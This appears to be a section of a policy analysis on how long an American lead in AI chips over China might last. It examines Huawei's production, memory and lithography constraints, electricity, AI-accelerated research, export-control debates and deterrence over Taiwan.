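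A nine-month lag would be longer than most lags measured earlier in 2026, and near the top of the six-to-ten-month range that AISI found in cyber tasks through most of 2025. It would give the United States a few more months of exclusive use of each new capability. Chan, too, expects the gap to widen in the near term. He also expects the shift to Chinese chips to make Chinese developers less vulnerable to foreign restrictions over time, and thinks the real test will be how well their models perform when trained entirely on those chips.

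## How long a hardware lead lasts

If Chinese developers have to rely on Chinese chips, the American lead depends on how fast China can make good ones. It also depends on Americans continuing to buy new chips, because a stock of AI chips loses its importance much sooner than a stock of warheads.

### Why the lead has to be bought again

Nuclear warheads keep their power for decades if technicians maintain them. Some in the American arsenal date from around 1980. Many contain tritium, a radioactive gas that decays by half about every 12 years, so technicians have to top it up.

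AI chips last for years too. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* assumes that many chips sold in 2023 or earlier are still in service, though it notes that people disagree about how long AI hardware lasts. Cloud companies have usually depreciated servers over about five or six years. But long before most chips wear out, newer ones outnumber and outperform them.

If the world's installed compute grows 2.5 times a year, it will be about 15.6 times as large after three years (2.5 × 2.5 × 2.5), and the chips in use today will supply 6.4% of the total. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that the compute added each quarter had grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. If additions keep growing steadily, the total stock will eventually grow at the same rate. Epoch AI's *AI chips* gives a newer figure, dated 18 November, of 2.6 times in a year for total capacity. At that rate today's chips would supply 5.7%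 of the total after three years.

Epoch AI earlier estimated that total computing power from Nvidia's chips alone had grown by a factor of 2.3 a year since 2019, and that the total from all the main chip designers had grown by a factor of 3.3 a year since 2022. It also estimated that the world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025.

| What grew | Growth per year | Today's chips as a share of the total after three years |
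|---|---|---|
| Nvidia chips since 2019 | 2.3 times | 8.2% |
| Compute added each quarter since 2024 | 2.5 times | 6.4% |
| All compute, latest year | 2.6 times | 5.7% |
| All compute in 2025 | 3 times | 3.7% |
| All compute since 2022 | 3.3 times | 2.8% |
| Capacity for running AI agents, latest year | 4.6 times | 1.0% |

The measure in the last row includes memory and the links between chips as well as raw processing power. Newer chips have improved faster on this measure, so a lead in running agents doesn't last as long as a lead in raw processing power.

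Chip failure rates matter little. If every chip a country now owns broke down within three years, the country would end up with only about 6% less compute than it would otherwise have had. It would lose far more if it stopped buying new chips. If it had ten times its rival's compute when it stopped, and the rival's compute kept growing 2.5 times a year, the rival would catch up in two and a half years.

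American companies have to spend heavily to keep their lead. According to CEPA, OpenAI's Stargate project involves nearly seven gigawatts of planned capacity and more than $500 billion of investment over four years. If investors became unwilling to fund spending on this scale, the American lead could shrink even without a breakthrough in China.

Owners may replace chips that still work. Epoch AI reports that Nvidia claims its new Rubin chips deliver 5.4 times as much performance per megawatt as the previous generation. A company that can't get more electricity could therefore multiply its compute by replacing its old chips.

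The 6% figure exaggerates the decline in one way, because an old chip can still do everything it did when it was new, and better algorithms let it do more. Chips that can run a thousand hacking agents in 2026 can still run them in 2029. But by then the target's engineers will probably be using better models to look for flaws in their own networks.

### How many chips China can make

Estimates of Huawei's AI chip production have varied by a factor of five. Jeffrey Kessler, who oversees export controls at the US Commerce Department, estimated that Huawei would make at most 200,000 in 2025. *China's AI and semiconductor sector showing strong growth despite US export controls* (Combs, 2025) reported that the investment bank Jefferies was more optimistic, and thought Huawei could reach "serious numbers" if more of the chips it made worked. Nvidia told the American government that Huawei would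 sell a million, according to The Wire China. Epoch now estimates that Huawei produced 800,000.

Nvidia and the Commerce Department both had reasons to prefer their own figures. A high estimate helps Nvidia argue that export controls have created a strong competitor, while a low one suggests that the department's controls are working. Huawei could also sell more chips than Chinese factories could have made alone, because it used foreign parts. A teardown of its main chip for 2025 found processors made by TSMC and memory from South Korea.

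A Council on Foreign Relations analysis assumed that Huawei would produce 800,000 chips in 2025, two million in 2026 and four million in 2027, assumptions it called "very aggressive". The 2025 figure now looks about right. Even on these assumptions, Huawei's output of computing power would fall from 5% of Nvidia's in 2025 to 2% in 2027, because Nvidia's would grow faster.

For 2026 the estimates are closer together. Epoch expects Huawei to make 1.5 million AI chips, and The Wall Street Journal's sources gave the same number, according to World Journal's *華為逆襲 今年AI晶片出貨將倍增*. Epoch expects Nvidia to make 5.9 million. Nvidia's chips are also much faster, so their combined computing power would equal that of 23 million H100s, compared with 880,000 for Huawei's.

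At that rate the American lead would grow if China had to rely on its own factories. Epoch assumes that Huawei accounts for about 80% of the AI compute China produces, which would put Chinese production at roughly 1.1 million H100-equivalents in 2026. Adding that to the 2.8 million that ChinaTalk estimates China already uses would increase China's compute by about 40% in a year. If American compute grew 2.5 times over the same year, a lead of seven to one would become 13 to one. This is an extreme case, because Chinese companies still buy weaker Nvidia chips, smuggle better ones and rent others abroad.

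Huawei is trying to catch up by designing chips faster. In September it brought forward its next chip, the Ascend 960, by three quarters, to early 2027, and it plans successors for 2028 and 2029 (City News Service, *Huawei Accelerates Ascend AI Chip Roadmap as Super-Node Deployments Scale Up*). But the company admitted that it cannot meet demand (Peddie, 2026, *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again*). Epoch expects Huawei's chips to stay three to four years behind Nvidia's until at least 2030, but Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, told investors that Chinese chips were only two years behind.

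Part of this disagreement is about whether to compare single chips or whole systems. Huawei links far more chips in one system than Nvidia does, and its 8,192-chip system is due in late 2026. Morgan Stanley analyst Charlie Chan argues that such systems are reducing Huawei's disadvantage. Epoch agrees that Huawei competes best on whole systems, but warns that data can be delayed between distant chips, and that large systems use more power and fail more often.

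It is also unclear how well Huawei's systems can train a frontier model. Epoch reports that DeepSeek tried to train one on them and had to go back to Nvidia, even though Huawei sent its own engineers to help. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* reports that DeepSeek later adapted its V4 model to run on Huawei's chips. Running a model is easier than training one, however. Paul Triolo told VOA that 2027 will be "a critical year" for showing whether Chinese systems can sustain long training runs.

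### Memory, chipmaking machines and electricity

China's immediate problem is its supply of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips placed beside an AI chip's processor. Without HBM, the processor spends much of its time waiting for data. Chinese companies stockpiled about 13 million stacks of foreign HBM before the United States restricted sales in December 2024. Epoch expects that supply to run out in 2026, and its estimate of Huawei's production shows that there is little Chinese HBM to replace it.

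| Source of memory | Huawei AI chips in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Slower memory, probably Chinese | 750,000 |
| Foreign HBM stockpiled by 2024 or smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 |
| Chinese HBM | 240,000 |
| HBM smuggled in 2026 | 80,000 |

China's memory makers are expanding quickly, but Nvidia's chips are improving quickly too. Epoch compares Nvidia's output with what Huawei could make using only Chinese HBM. In 2026 Nvidia has 73 times as much usable memory and gets 2.7 times as much computing power from each gigabyte, for nearly 200 times the total computing power. By 2028 its lead in memory falls to 11 times, but its lead in computing power per gigabyte rises to nine times, so Nvidia still produces about 100 times as much computing power.

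Smuggling high-bandwidth memory (HBM) could help Huawei without bringing it close to Nvidia. In 2028, even if Huawei smuggled ten times as much HBM as Chinese factories supplied to it, at a cost of more than $40 billion, its output would reach only 11% of Nvidia's. Epoch also estimated that, under very optimistic assumptions about Chinese memory production, Huawei would make 12% to 18% as much computing power in 2030 as Nvidia is likely to make in 2028.

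These figures compare raw computing speed, which matters most for training. Running a model often depends more on memory bandwidth, the rate at which memory delivers data, and Huawei's best 2026 chip may offer as much bandwidth per dollar as Nvidia's B300. China's hardware disadvantage is therefore smaller for running existing models than for training new ones.

Liang says the main obstacle is a shortage of advanced factories rather than memory, and expects the shortage to ease in about five years. Mint's *America's chip restrictions are biting in China* reports that in 2025 the Chinese government began allocating the output of SMIC, the country's largest chip manufacturer, to put Huawei first. Around the same time, SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, forecast that SMIC would soon have enough capacity to stop being Huawei's bottleneck.

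SMIC's capacity is uncertain. Factories make chips on silicon discs called wafers, and SemiAnalysis expected SMIC to be able to process 45,000 advanced wafers a month by the end of 2025 and 80,000 in 2027. World Journal reports that Chinese chipmakers together aim to go from about 30,000 a month in 2025 to more than 500,000 by 2030. The 2025 figures differ, perhaps because analysts disagree about what counts as advanced. Increasing the number of wafers more than 15-fold in five years is extremely ambitious, and Huawei's chips would still be slower even if the chipmakers managed it.

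China's chips are slower because it cannot buy extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the finest circuits. SMIC uses older machines and repeats the printing several times, but still fits only about half as many transistors into a given area as TSMC. Analysts cited by World Journal think China needs at least ten years to build EUV machines as good as today's, and the most pessimistic say 50.

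Making bigger chips to compensate wastes silicon, because a large chip is more likely to contain a flaw. In Epoch's example, if 70% of 137-square-millimetre phone chips work, the same density of flaws would leave only 12% of 800-square-millimetre chips working. Huawei is instead stacking one layer of circuits on top of another. It has started with phones and plans its first stacked AI chip for 2030. Nvidia expects to ship one in 2028.

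Electricity is the one input that China has in abundance, generating more than twice as much as the United States. Huawei's chips use it less efficiently than Nvidia's. The Horinger data centre gets about 480 H100-equivalents per megawatt, by Epoch AI's figures, and Colossus 2 gets nearly 1,200. Even at Horinger's rate, all the AI chips Huawei makes in 2026 would need less than two gigawatts. Nvidia's would need nearly 20 gigawatts at Colossus 2's rate, much of it in the United States, where grid connections are slow. A lack of electricity could therefore slow the United States, but China's surplus can't make up for its shortage of chips.

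### When AI does the research

The United States' lead in chips looks likely to last until about 2030 if it keeps buying them and its export controls hold. The lead might matter more over time because AI can help improve AI. CNAS expects a "self-reinforcing cycle" in which experiments produce better algorithms, which let the same chips do more research.

Followers would still copy the leader's methods, but the same delay would leave them further behind if algorithms improved faster. Suppose algorithms become four times as efficient every year and the follower gets each improvement six months late. The leader's software is always twice as efficient as the follower's, which turns a ten-to-one lead in chips into an effective lead of 20 to one. If AI researchers raised the pace to a hundredfold a year, a six-month delay would make the leader's software ten times as efficient and its effective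 lead 100 to one.

Whether research speeds up like this depends on how quickly improvements become harder to find. Suppose a company takes 12 months to double the efficiency of its software, and the better software doubles the amount of research it can do. If the next doubling takes 1.5 times as much research as the first, it will arrive in nine months, and progress speeds up. If it takes three times as much, it will arrive in 18 months, and progress slows down even though AI is doing more of the work.

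In 2026, AI laboratories published self-reported figures on AI's role in their own research. In a September post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic said that its Claude models led 26% of its AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. The same month, OpenAI said in *Research acceleration* that it had built an "automated research intern" that could, under human direction, do work that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Help Net Security reported that a person had to intervene in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that the intern completed successfully.

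These figures are a poor measure of how much faster research is going. If AI did 26% of the work instantly and people did the rest at their old speed, research would take 74% as long as before, so it would be about 35% faster. That would be a big gain for one company, but far from an explosion. Cunningham and colleagues (2026) find that the feedback loops are not yet strong enough for self-sustaining acceleration.

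"Not yet" matters because Anthropic's figure went from almost nothing to a quarter in six months. But a government can't base a threat today on an acceleration that may happen later. If it came, experiments would probably still need chips, and a country with a tenth of the compute would have trouble keeping up.

### What the controls are worth

The possibility of explosive progress also divides people over export controls. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's former national security adviser, and Tal Feldman argued in *Foreign Affairs* in January 2026 that many decisions about chips depend on whether AI is heading towards superintelligence or a long plateau. They thought that if superintelligence is achievable, rivals would find it hard to copy quickly, and the United States should tighten controls at every stage of the supply chain.

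Brookings' *If superintelligence isn’t imminent, the Trump administration may be right to loosen* (2026) accepts this reasoning but draws the opposite conclusion. It argues that a delay of a few years would be extremely valuable if superintelligence were close, because American companies would reach it first and might keep a permanent advantage. But it also argues that progress from ever larger models has "hit a wall", so strict controls would mostly cost American companies their sales in China and help Chinese chipmakers replace them.

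The claim about a wall looks weaker now than when Brookings published it in February 2026, two months before AISI recorded Claude Mythos Preview's jump in hacking ability. But Brookings could still be right to doubt that superintelligence is close, because fast progress in hacking doesn't prove that it is.

Its conditional argument is also too simple. A government might want to deny China chips for surveillance or cyberattacks even if superintelligence never arrives. Still, when superintelligence arrives matters a great deal. If controls preserve a large lead until 2030 and superintelligence arrives in 2029, they could determine who gets it first. If it arrives in 2045, China will have had time to build its own EUV machines, and American controls will have been one of its main reasons to build them.

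### Waiting, bargaining or acting early

A rival decides when to act by comparing the result of acting now with the result it expects from acting later. Suppose China would gain 50 from some action against Taiwan but expects to suffer 80 in harm if it acts today. It would lose 30 overall, so it holds back. If it also thinks the American lead will have faded in five years and the expected harm will then be only 20, it expects a net gain of 30 from waiting. The lead then delays the action without giving China a reason to abandon it.

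Postponement can be worth a lot. A new leader may want different things, and five years is long enough for Taiwan to buy many drones and missiles. Nuclear deterrence also has to succeed every year. But during the Cold War, neither side could count on the other's warheads becoming harmless by a certain date. China, however, can read forecasts of when its chip factories will catch up. Believing Liang would give a Chinese leader a good reason to wait about five years for the shortage to ease.

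A rival that expects to fall further behind gains nothing by waiting. It may give up the action if it never cared much about it, or if more effort seems unlikely to help. It may also bargain, ideally early, while it still has something to trade. China could offer secure mineral supplies or limits on its nuclear forces today, but would get less for them once the United States had other mines and better missile defences.

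The danger is that the rival acts early, for the same reasons that might lead it to attack data centres. In the summer of 1941 the United States cut off Japan's oil. Japan had perhaps two years' supply in storage and little prospect of replacing it. That December it attacked Pearl Harbor, while its navy could still fight. A chip ban puts less time pressure on China, because using a chip doesn't consume it and China can make some of its own. But an opinion column in Hindustan Times warns that the real risk may come when Russia and China realise how quickly their relative positions are getting worse.

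A compute lead is therefore more likely to prevent an action permanently if the rival expects the lead to last and can tolerate being behind. American officials cannot easily tell what China expects, since even their estimates of Huawei's output were wrong by a factor of about four. If they thought the lead would last and China thought it would soon end, they would see several quiet years in the Taiwan Strait as successful deterrence, even though China was only waiting for the lead to end.
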